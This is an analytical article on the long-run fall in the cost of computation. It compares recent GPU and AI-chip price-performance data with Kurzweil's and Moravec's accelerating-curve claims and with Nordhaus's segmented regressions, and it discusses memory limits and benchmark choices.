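AI Impacts saw no sign of slowing within its six years of data. Performance per dollar improved faster for GPUs typical of AI research than for the full set of 470, while for the top GPUs of each date it took about three years to double. The choice of GPUs therefore affects any chart limited to AI hardware, such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which includes only GPUs that developers have used to train major AI models.

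*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), written for Epoch AI, gives a rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. Prices also differ in what they cover. In a chart of leading data-centre hardware, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price of each GPU includes a share of the rest of the server.

The newest figure in the table is calculated differently. Epoch AI adds up the bit-operations per second of all chips of 24 types sold in a quarter and divides the total by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. The result is the price-performance of the average dollar spent on AI chips, excluding servers. It rose by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

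That growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Twelve quarters with one such change are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison supports it. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip, has 37 times the price-performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

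Some of the latest gain depends on using very short numbers. The GB300 does 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as its Blackwell predecessor, the GB200, but the two are about equally fast with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's figures imply prices of about $42,000 for the GB300 and $37,000 for the GB200, so a buyer whose programs need 8-bit arithmetic got slightly less computation per dollar from the newer chip.

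### Wikipedia's list

Wikipedia has a list of what a billion FLOP/s cost at various dates. For each date it takes the cheapest hardware that could reach that speed in theory, or adds up several machines for the years when no single one could. A former chip designer who commented on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* counted how long each hundredfold fall in the list took:

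| Hundredfold fall | Years taken | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2003 | 6 | 0.9 years |
| 2003 to 2012 | 9 | 1.4 years |
| 2012 to 2023 | 11 | 1.7 years |

By this count, the same progress took almost twice as long at the end as at the beginning. The list also moves from central processors to GPUs in its later years. The later falls in cost include some of the one-time gain from that switch and would have taken even longer without it.

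The entries are unreliable. AI Impacts spent about half an hour in 2015 trying to confirm the newest one and failed. Its price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts had found elsewhere. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold error in one entry is half of a hundredfold fall, which could move a date by about five years at the pace of the last two rows. The list supports the view that growth slowed after 2003, but it can't show by how much. Even its slowest doubling time is shorter than the 2.5 years for GPUs in general, probably because the list uses the cheapest hardware of each date and its unadjusted theoretical speed.

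### Chip prices in 2026

The most detailed purchase prices are for 2025. The table converts Epoch AI's estimates into the cost of a trillion 8-bit operations per second and includes the RTX 4090 at its 2022 price for comparison.

| Chip | Seller or owner | Cost of a trillion 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | $13 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | $8.50 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | $7.50 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | $3.00 |
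| RTX 4090 | Nvidia | $2.40 |
| TPU v6e | Google | $2.20 |

Amazon's and Google's chips look cheap partly because the two companies did not sell them, and Epoch AI priced them at what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices include its own profit. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's newer TPUv7 delivered up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in tests on a large language model. The TPU v6e's advantage over the GB300 in rated performance per dollar is much larger.

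Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each in November 2026, and demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Rents also suggest that old chips have kept much of their value. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 that runs all year earns $24,000, close to its 2025 purchase price of $26,000. (The owner still has to pay for electricity, a building and the rest of the server.)

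Memory now accounts for a larger share of the cost of making an AI chip. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, at 63 percent of component costs, up from 52 percent in early 2024. If the cost of the other components stayed the same, spending on memory per chip rose by 57 percent. Memory did not necessarily become more expensive per gigabyte, because chips now carry more of it. A GB200 has about 186 gigabytes, and a GB300 has about 288.

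Higher memory prices alone would probably slow the fall in the cost of computation rather than reverse it. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia's cost of revenue was $17 billion on revenue of $61 billion, or 28 percent. If all of that had been spent on components, and memory made up 63 percent of component costs, memory would have been about 18 percent of the selling price. Doubling the price of memory would add 18 percent to the price of a chip if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost. At Epoch AI's growth rate, this would cancel about five months of progress. However, a seller can raise prices by more than its costs rise when demand exceeds supply, and these accounts are almost three years old.

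The price buyers pay for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, therefore mostly determines whether the fall in cost has slowed in 2026. Rubin is not among the 24 chip types in Epoch AI's series. Chips bought in 2025 had 91 percent better price-performance than those bought in 2024, so buyers would have to pay much more per chip to undo even that one year's gain.

### What FLOP/s leave out

The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, provides more than three times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as a GB300, according to the table of chip prices. AI companies still buy the GB300 because they are often limited by something other than arithmetic, such as memory. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a large model.

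Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example. A rack of 72 GB200s runs Kimi K2.6, an open language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. A user sends a text of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and gets 1,000 back. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the parameters from memory again:

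1. At four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes.
2. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds.
3. Reading them for 1,000 tokens takes about 870 milliseconds.
4. All the arithmetic for the text and the answer takes 1.5 milliseconds.

With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, and doubling their speed would save less than a millisecond. The operator avoids this by serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user. Arithmetic becomes the limit only at about 870 users. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved only about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed.

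*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index of how much work a chip can do when it runs a trained model, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the index rates the newer GB300 at about 25 times the H100 for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. In 8-bit FLOP/s, the ratio is only 2.5.

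Memory capacity can explain much of the difference. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes, and Kimi K2.6 takes up 500, which leaves about 18 gigabytes per chip for the text that users' agents are working on. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 per chip, or 16 times as much. The links between chips matter as well: in the index, GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

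At $42,000 for a GB300 and $26,000 for an H100, the GB300 has about 1.5 times the H100's price-performance in 8-bit FLOP/s and about 15 times its price-performance on the index. In a benchmark reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, 41 times as many as the 1.4 supported by an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

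Such ratios depend heavily on the model used. A model that nearly fills the older system's memory makes that system look very poor, and a smaller one would narrow the gap. Knight's decision to give computers credit for memory raised the same difficulty with the machines of the 1950s. Counting memory also affects current growth rates. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the total 8-bit computing capacity of the same stock of chips grew 2.6-fold.

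## The case for one accelerating curve

On a chart of the whole twentieth century, the jump to electronics and the slow 1970s look like small deviations from one rising line. Moravec, Kurzweil and the investor Steve Jurvetson have each argued that this line matters more than the history of any one technology, and that it bends upward because doubling times keep shrinking. If they are right, forecasts based only on recent chips will be far too low.

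### Why one technology's limits might not matter

Moravec estimated that the doubling time fell from two years in the period after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He saw hints in his chart that it would become even shorter.

Moravec also answered engineers who expected progress to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were about three micrometres wide, many engineers warned that heat, radiation and stray atoms would soon prevent further shrinking. Chips then improved faster than before. Engineers repeated these warnings in 1996, as features approached 0.1 micrometres. Moravec pointed out that in the 1970s laboratories already had solutions, which companies paid to develop once the need became acute.

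In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) turned the argument into a general law. His chart of computing power covers five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. When one technology's curve flattens, engineers switch to another technology, and the combined curve keeps rising.

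Jurvetson has kept the chart up to date on steve.blog. In his version, the best value shifts from Intel's processors to Nvidia's GPUs, and then to chips designed only for neural networks, such as Tesla's. He sees no mark of the Depression or the world wars on the curve, and he advises businesses to plan for another 20 years of the same trend.

His summary figures are inconsistent, however. He writes that the computing power available for $1,000 doubled every two years at first and every year for the past 35 years. That would be about 80 doublings over 125 years, or a 10^24-fold gain. The chart shows a 10^19-fold gain, or about 63 doublings. If 35 of them took a year each, the other 28 took more than three years each.

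### The formula and its doubling times

Kurzweil gave an equation for his curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In simplified form it is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In an ordinary exponential, the power of ten rises by the same amount every year. Here that power contains an exponential of its own, so the growth rate becomes 3.4 times as large each century. The doubling time follows from the equation:

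doubling time in years = 4.1 ÷ 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 1980 | 94,000 | 1.5 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 0.91 years |
| 2026 | 110 million billion | 0.88 years |

The doubling time halves every 57 years. Moravec's estimates shrink much faster, from two years to one in about two decades.

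Kurzweil derived the double exponential by assuming that computing power is proportional to what engineers know about building computers. He also assumed that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by the resources devoted to computing, and that those resources grow exponentially. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to the resources, so it also grows exponentially.

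The derivation gives the right shape of curve but doesn't fit the curve's numbers. A 3.4-fold rise in the growth rate over a century implies that resources grew by only 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put them at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, so at that rate they would have been about $280 billion a year in 1900, when the best machines were Hollerith's tabulators. Actual spending must have grown far faster, so on Kurzweil's assumptions doubling times should have shrunk far more than they did.

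### A statistical test

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether progress had been faster than exponential. They used Koh and Magee's data on storage, data transmission and computing speed, with one series for performance and one for performance per dollar for each. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the machines in each series that beat everything before them.

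They fitted a curve with one adjustable number, λ, that controls its bend:

log y = (1 ÷ λ) × log(1 + λ × (α + βt))

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the curve's level and slope. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. For example, it might fall from three years in 1900 to two in 1950, one in 2000 and zero in 2050. The formula would then give infinite performance in 2050, so this kind of growth has to end before that date. A double exponential avoids this problem because its doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage and never reaches zero.

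In all six series, λ was significantly negative in the statistical sense. Nagy and colleagues also accounted for the tendency of a machine above the trend to be followed by others above it, which makes the results of simple regressions look more certain than they are. They concluded that none of the series is a plain exponential.

Two straight lines joined at a kink also fit better than a single line, so this result does not establish a smooth acceleration. Nagy and colleagues compared the candidates using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The kinked line scored better than their smooth curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the smooth curve in four. All the differences were too small to show which model was best. They still distrusted the kinked line for forecasting, because allowing one change of trend leaves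 no reason to rule out another.

The data also limit what the test can show about Moravec's and Kurzweil's claims. Koh and Magee took most of their figures for computing from Moravec, so the test is not independent of his chart. They published in 2006, too early to capture the slowdown in central processors.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg had tried a similar fit on Moravec's numbers. He reported that growth was faster than exponential but did not follow a curve that reaches infinity. He also doubted that MIPS was a valid measure for comparing very different machines.

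### Plotting only the best machines

Jurvetson says each dot on his chart marks the frontier of its day, and that thousands of others, not shown, would fall below it, including everything from Intel in the 13 years before his 2023 update. Plotting only frontier machines lets a historian with incomplete records follow the best machines without tracking every other model, and it prevents a shift in the mix of ordinary machines from distorting the trend.

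But a few machines then determine the curve's whole shape. The table below splits the period from ENIAC to the Dell of 2000 at each of three machines in turn, using McCallum's speeds and his prices, unadjusted for inflation.

| Machine in the middle | Doubling time from ENIAC | Doubling time to the Dell |
|---|---|---|
| Altair 8800, 1975 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| VAX-11/780, 1979 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
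| Osborne-1, 1981 | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |

The growth rate almost doubles if the VAX is the middle data point, much as Moravec described, but it falls if the Altair is used instead. A strict frontier chart must use the Altair because it had by far the best price-performance of the three, even though it was a bare kit and its speed is an estimate. The Osborne-1 is the fairest choice because it was a complete small computer, and using it gives a mild acceleration.

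Frontier charts are also biased towards overstated speeds. A machine whose speed is overstated may become a record and stay on the chart, while one whose speed is understated is left off. One overrated machine can also hide several years of real progress, because later models appear on the chart only if they beat it.

Records are sparse before 1940 and plentiful after 1960, so some of the rise may come from having more known machines from which to pick the best. If the price-performance of machines sold in the same year typically varies by a factor of three either way, the best of 500 machines will be, on average, about eight times better than the best of five. That is only three doublings, compared with the 50 or 60 on these charts.

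Moravec's chart has a different bias because it includes ordinary machines. Its points lie closer together in the 1990s, which he attributed to competition driving out machines that offered poor value. When the worst machines disappear, the average rises even if the best ones improve no faster, and this could account for part of the bend in his chart.

### Whether changes of benchmark create the bend

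In his reply to Sandberg, Moravec explained how he converted test scores to MIPS. He counted one point on the 1992 SPEC tests as 1 MIPS, one point on the 1995 tests as 40 MIPS, and one point on MacBench, a test for Apple computers, as 0.66 MIPS. He found that the tests usually agreed to within a factor of two.

An error of a factor of two matters when a doubling time is estimated over only a few years. A doubling time of 12 months from 1990 to 1997 gives seven doublings. If one of them came from a mismatch between tests, the true doubling time was 14 months, and the improvement on the 18 months of the 1980s was four months rather than six.

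Counting memory has a larger effect on the early part of the curve. Between ENIAC and the IBM 7090, price-performance doubled every 1.5 years on Knight's index, which includes memory, but every 4.5 years if performance is measured by addition speed alone. A chart based on additions would show slow growth in the 1950s and a stronger acceleration afterwards, so the choice of benchmark can create or hide a bend in the curve.

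After 2005 the switch from the timed speed of central processors to the theoretical peak of GPUs clearly favours acceleration.

### Kurzweil's newer chart

The main chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) starts in 1939 instead of 1900 and plots the best price-performance achieved up to 2023. Kurzweil describes it as a "roughly straight line". In a Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it absolutely straight, with the same gain every year for 81 years. That would mean a constant doubling time, which contradicts his double exponential.

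He often cites a total gain in price-performance of 75 quadrillion times. The chart's first machine, a German computer from 1939, did 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he gave 130 billion for a Google computer at the top of the chart and half a trillion for a newer Nvidia chip. Only the Nvidia chip gives a gain of about 75 quadrillion; the Google computer gives about 19 quadrillion, close to the 20 quadrillion he cited in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. With either machine as the endpoint, price-performance doubled about every 1.5 years on average.

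The step from 19 to 75 quadrillion may mostly reflect a change in the kind of arithmetic being counted. At Epoch AI's 2025 price, Nvidia's GB200 does about 133 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar, almost the same as the Google machine's figure. Using 4-bit numbers doubles a Blackwell chip's rated speed, and counting matrices that are half zeros doubles it again, which raises the GB200's figure to about 500 billion.

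The book has enough other figures to test whether the curve bends. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, adjusted for inflation. Dividing the total growth up to the Google machine by 11,200 gives the growth before 2005.

| Period | Doubling time from Kurzweil's newer figures | Average doubling time from his 2005 equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2005 | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
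| 2005–2023 | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |

The newer chart still bends a little, but the equation fitted the past much better than it forecast the future. It implied a gain of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023, while Kurzweil's own figure is a twentieth of that. The bend also depends on moving to a different kind of hardware, since GPUs alone would have gained only about 150 times over that period.

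Starting in 1939 also removes most of the original curve's bend. According to the book, approximations for older machines extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. At 1.5 years per doubling, a 1905 machine should have had about one seven-millionth of the price-performance of the 1939 computer. The Burroughs adding machine of 1905 cost roughly $11,000 in 2023 money and took 3.3 seconds per addition. That is about 0.00003 additions per second per dollar, four times the figure for the 1939 computer. The comparison leaves out the clerk's pay, and an addition is not the same as a programmed calculation, but neither difference comes close to a factor of a million, so the straight line can't extend that far back. Nordhaus interprets the same change as a break in the trend around the Second World War.

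Some disputes about these charts come from loose use of the word "exponential". When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi questioned exponential trends in computing, Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had denied that computers had greatly improved. MIRI explained that Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil meant something much broader. MIRI also noted that Kurzweil's 2005 book projected continued exponential growth in processor clock speeds to 2016, which did not happen.

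### Moravec's forecast for the 2020s

Moravec expected a $1,000 computer of the 2020s to match the human brain, whose computing power he estimated at 100 million MIPS. He started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. He then scaled this figure up by volume, since the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

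By one measure, the forecast came true early in the decade. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, cost $1,600, or about $880 in 1997 dollars, and runs at 82.6 trillion FLOP/s. That is about 260 million MIPS at the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS implied by Nordhaus's 2007 figures, or 65 million at the ratio for the large parallel machines in McCallum's table.

But Moravec's MIPS described general-purpose computers running ordinary programs. The Dell of 2000 provided 734 MIPS per $1,000. Coyle and Hampton's best result for central processors is a 530-fold fall in cost from 2000 to 2022, which would bring this to about 400,000 MIPS, still 250 times too low. (The estimate applies a trend for chips to a whole computer, so it is rough.)

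No conversion factor can close this gap, because a GPU's advantage depends on the program. Moravec knew the problem from the Deep Blue chess computer. Its special chips examined moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general computer could, but for other work the machine had only about a thousand MIPS. In 1992 he also tried to run a robot-mapping program on the Connection Machine CM-2, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He tried rearranging the work half a dozen times but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk, because the processors spent too long exchanging data.

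Moravec's forecast also included memory. He observed that computers usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, and he estimated that the brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24,000 megabytes, about 4,000 times too few, so his prediction was badly wrong for memory, though it was right for parallel arithmetic.

Even a fully correct forecast would have been weak evidence for acceleration, because a constant doubling time of 18 months would have been enough to meet it. Price-performance had to double every 1.2 to 1.7 years to rise from the Dell's 734 MIPS per $1,000 to 100 million during the 2020s.

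### A thousandfold gain by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, fits a curve by eye to Kurzweil's chart and finds that price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023. It projects from this curve a gain of roughly 1,000 times by 2030, compared with about ten times on an ordinary exponential. A tenfold gain in seven years is a doubling every 2.1 years, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives for GPUs used in machine learning.

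The thousandfold figure is higher than the stated doubling time implies. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives about a 185-fold gain, and a thousandfold gain requires an average doubling time of 0.7 years. The author called the numbers rough but would have expected at least a hundredfold gain.

The starting point is also doubtful. The post places AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card, on the long-term trend. The card performs about 80 trillion FLOP/s per $1,000, but Kurzweil's equation gives 130 times as many calculations per $1,000 for 2023. Inflation since 2005 can explain a factor of only about 1.6, so the card was already far below the curve given by the published equation.

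The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are far enough apart to test:

| Path from 2023 | Gain by 2025 | Gain by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times by 2030, at a steady rate | 7.2 times | 19 times |
| Doubling every 0.93 years | 4.4 times | 9.4 times |
| Ten times by 2030 | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |

The post gives a price of $30,603 for Nvidia's H100, or $15.50 per trillion 8-bit operations per second, excluding the speedup for matrices with many zeros. At Epoch AI's prices for 2025, the same speed, measured on the same basis, cost $7.50 on a GB200 and $8.50 on a GB300. Price-performance therefore improved by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 in two years, almost exactly what the ordinary exponential predicts.

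The chips that were cheapest for their speed improved less. The same speed cost $2.40 on an RTX 4090 in 2022, and the best figure among Epoch AI's 2025 prices was $2.20, for Google's TPU v6e. New gaming cards might have done better, but speed per dollar on a curve of frontier machines should have risen by much more than a tenth.

A doubling time of 0.93 years would have cut the H100's $15.50 to about $1.65 by 2026, while the ordinary exponential would have cut it to about $5.80. Complete purchase prices for 2026 are not available, but rents make the $1.65 figure very unlikely. In October 2026 customers still paid almost as much to rent an H100 for a year as the chip had cost to buy in 2025. They would have little reason to do that if they could easily get nine times as much computing per dollar from a new chip. Scarcity raises rents, but it also raises what buyers pay for computation.

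Data on whole systems also show slower improvement than Kurzweil's equation predicts. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year. Price-performance therefore doubled about every three years, a gain of about four times in six years, while Kurzweil's equation gives about 90 times. The three-year figure is sensitive to rounding because it comes from the difference between two fast growth rates, but rounding error could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

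The LessWrong post anticipated results like these. A sample of a few years covers only one technology, and GPUs may be on the flat part of their S-curve. The next technology could bring prices back to the trend. The post also argued that price-performance can improve without faster chips, if manufacturers reduce their costs or competition reduces their profits.

Lower profits could not contribute much. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia's revenue was 3.6 times its cost of revenue, so selling at cost would have produced a one-time gain of fewer than two doublings. A commenter on the post pointed out that AMD, which made the author's chosen card, had an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

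The argument about short samples is stronger, because a series of GPU prices can't show how a successor will perform. But Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2023 don't fit the curve either. They include a change of technology, from central processors to AI chips, and still show a doubling time of 1.3 years instead of the 1.0 his equation required. He claims that at any point in the last hundred years, an ordinary exponential forecast for the next decade would have been too low. Yet in 2005 the equation gave a doubling time of 1.1 years, and holding that rate constant would have overestimated the gain by 2023 about fivefold. The lengthening intervals in Wikipedia's list also suggest slower growth.

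A new technology could still produce a large jump before 2030. Price-performance had improved roughly twofold by 2025, so it would have to double about every seven months for five years to reach a thousandfold gain.

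## The case for distinct periods

Nordhaus described the record as a few straight lines joined at kinks, with price-performance growing at a roughly steady rate for a decade or more before changing to a faster or slower one. His evidence is a regression that estimates a separate rate for each period and a test for the date of the largest change.

### A line that can bend every ten years

Nordhaus fitted the following line to the real cost of computation on 235 machines:

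ln(cost) = a + b × year + c1945 × (years since 1945) + c1955 × (years since 1955) + … + c1995 × (years since 1995)

Each count of years is zero until its starting date, so the slope before 1945 is b. From 1945 it is b + c1945, from 1955 it is b + c1945 + c1955, and so on. A negative c means cost began to fall faster at that date, and a positive c means the fall slowed. If every c were zero, the model would be one straight line over the whole record.

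For example, a machine from 1960 comes 15 years after 1945 and five years after 1955. By his estimates, the logarithm of cost changed between 1945 and 1960 by 15 × (−0.006 − 0.445) + 5 × 0.026 = −6.64, so computation in 1960 cost about 1/760 of what it did in 1945.

| Segment | Change in yearly rate | t-statistic | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | – | – | 0.6% | 115 years |
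| 1945–1955 | 44.5 points faster | 6.8 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 2.6 points slower | 0.2 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 6.2 points slower | 0.6 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 14.7 points slower | 1.9 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52.7 points faster | 6.3 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 13.5 points slower | 1.2 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The rates are logarithmic. The t-statistic is the size of a change divided by its standard error, and chance alone rarely produces a value above about 2. Only the changes of 1945 and 1985 clearly exceed that threshold. The change of 1955 could be anything from 19 points faster to 24 points slower.

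The doubling time of 115 years before 1945 is also imprecise. The data fit a doubling every 27 years about as well as they fit a slight rise in cost.

The three slowdowns of 1955, 1965 and 1975 add up to 23.5 points. Each could be due to chance, but three in a row are more convincing. The published table doesn't show whether the total is significant, because the errors of neighbouring estimates are not independent.

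### The date of the largest break

The regression can bend only at dates chosen in advance. To find the best date for a single break, Nordhaus used a Chow test, which compares one line through all the data with two lines, one for the machines before a given year and one for those after it. In its standard form, the test calculates

F = [(E − E1 − E2) ÷ k] ÷ [(E1 + E2) ÷ (N − 2k)]

E is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and E1 and E2 are the sums around the two separate lines. N is the number of machines, and each line has k = 2 coefficients, its level and slope. A large F means that splitting the data reduces the error much more than two extra coefficients would by chance. Repeating the calculation for every year shows which date fits best.

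The best-fitting date for the break was 1944, but neighbouring years fitted almost as well. The result places the break around the Second World War without linking it to any one machine.

In his 2002 version, Nordhaus allowed a single break in 1940 and found that the annual growth rate rose by 40 points, with a t-statistic of 27.7. Trying many dates makes it easier to find a break by chance, but this break is too large for that to matter.

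### Why a smooth curve fits badly

Doubling times always shorten in a double exponential, but in Nordhaus's regression they lengthen from 1.5 to 3.2 years over the three decades after 1955, drop to 0.9 years, and then lengthen again.

The size of the changes is stronger evidence for distinct periods than their direction, since none of the slowdowns is clearly significant. In Kurzweil's equation, the growth rate rises by four to seven points from one of these postwar segments to the next, whereas in the regression it rises by between 36 and 69 points in 1985.

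Kurzweil's equation and the regression nearly agree for 1945 to 2006. The equation gives a 350-billion-fold gain and the regression gives a 2.8-trillion-fold gain, a difference of three doublings out of about 40. They differ widely for 1900 to 1945, when the equation gives a 25,000-fold gain and the regression gives a gain of about a third.

The kinked line that Nagy and colleagues tested could bend only once, so it could not have shown a slowdown between two accelerations.

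### The decade medians

As a simpler check, Nordhaus calculated how fast the real cost of computation fell from the median machine of one period to that of the next.

| Period | Cost of a fixed amount of computation (2006 dollars) | Yearly fall since previous period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $458 | – | – |
| Late 19th century | $146 | 3.8% | 18 years |
| 1900–1939 | $91.60 | 1.1% | 63 years |
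| 1940s | $25.70 | 5.3% | 13 years |
| 1950s | $0.76 | 38.9% | 1.8 years |
| 1960s | $0.034 | 42.7% | 1.6 years |
| 1970s | $0.00059 | 31.1% | 2.2 years |
| 1980s | $0.000047 | 28.8% | 2.4 years |
| 1990s | $0.000000021 | 74.2% | 0.9 years |
| 2000–2006 | $0.00000000014 | 60.6% | 1.1 years |

The 1950s figure corrects the misprinted $76.40, which would mean cost tripled after the 1940s and then fell 2,300-fold in the next decade. The 1980s labour cost, printed as 0.0000327 hours, seems to contain a similar error, because the growth rates on either side imply a tenth of that.

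Like the regression, the medians show little progress before the war, fast progress after it, then a slower period, and then the fastest progress of all. They come from the same machines, so they aren't an independent check on the data, but they show that the pattern doesn't depend on fitting a bent line or on a few extreme machines.

The median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s, yet computation on it cost less than a twelfth as much. Much of the progress in those years came from cheaper machines.

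### The total since hand calculation

From 1850 to 2006, Nordhaus found these overall gains:

| Measure | Gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.05 trillion times | 18.3% |
| Real cost | 7.1 trillion times | 19.1% |
| Cost relative to wages | 73 trillion times | 20.6% |

Other parts of the paper have different totals. The abstract gives a range of 1.7 to 76 trillion, and the conclusion gives a gain of about 2 trillion in constant dollars, which matches his figure for speed, not cost. Adding up the regression segments gives about 5 trillion for real cost, and the medians give 3.3 trillion.

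These discrepancies hardly matter for the rate of progress, because the difference between 2 and 7 trillion is less than two doublings out of 43. But the average rate for the whole period, a doubling every 3.6 years, is misleading. The regression shows almost no progress for 95 years and then a doubling about every year and a half for the next 61.

### Could errors have created the breaks?

Few of the prewar data are reliable, but errors in them can't explain the break in the 1940s. If cost had been falling at 45 percent a year since 1900, the machines of 1945 would have done over 600 million times as much computation for the same money as those of 1900. Known estimates for early machines differ by only around a factor of three.

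The break in 1945 is large even under the most generous estimate of prewar progress. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, estimated that speed increased a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, or 17 percent a year. If cost had fallen at that rate, its annual rate of decline would still have increased by 28 percentage points in 1945.

The dates of the later breaks are much less certain, because Nordhaus's two regressions allow the trend to change in different years. The 2007 version allows breaks in 1975 and 1985, and the 2002 version in 1970, 1980 and 1990. For 1980 to 1985, the estimated annual fall in cost is 22 percent in the 2007 version and 53 percent in the 2002 version.

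The two versions agree closely over longer spans. Between 1960 and 1985, cost fell about 2,700-fold in one and 2,500-fold in the other. Between 1975 and 1995, it fell about 14,600-fold and 13,600-fold. The data therefore give a good estimate of the total decline over 20 or 25 years, but not of how much of it occurred in each decade.

In the 2002 regression, a machine is typically a factor of about 3.5 above or below the line, which equals nearly three years of progress at the average postwar rate. Because of this scatter, a few unusual machines near a bend in the line can change the estimated rates on both sides of it.

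The start of the slow period also differs between the versions. In the 2002 text, Nordhaus called the 1960 slowdown significant, but its t-statistic in his table is 1.89, just below the usual threshold. In the 2007 regression, growth hardly slowed until 1975.

Dividing the postwar years at 1980 avoids most of this uncertainty. Nordhaus found that cost fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that. Price-performance doubled every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second.

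Changes of benchmark are a more serious concern because they happened at nearly the same time as the bends. The measure of speed in Nordhaus's chain changes around 1944, 1972, 1984 and 1993, and the bends are at 1945, 1975, 1985 and 1995.

A mismatch between benchmarks makes the series jump, which makes the regression line too steep or too flat for a few years. A threefold error spread over ten years changes the yearly rate by 11 points, which could account for the slowdowns of 1955 and 1965 and most of those of 1975 and 1995. The error would have to be about 86-fold to explain the acceleration of 1945, and about 190-fold to explain that of 1985.

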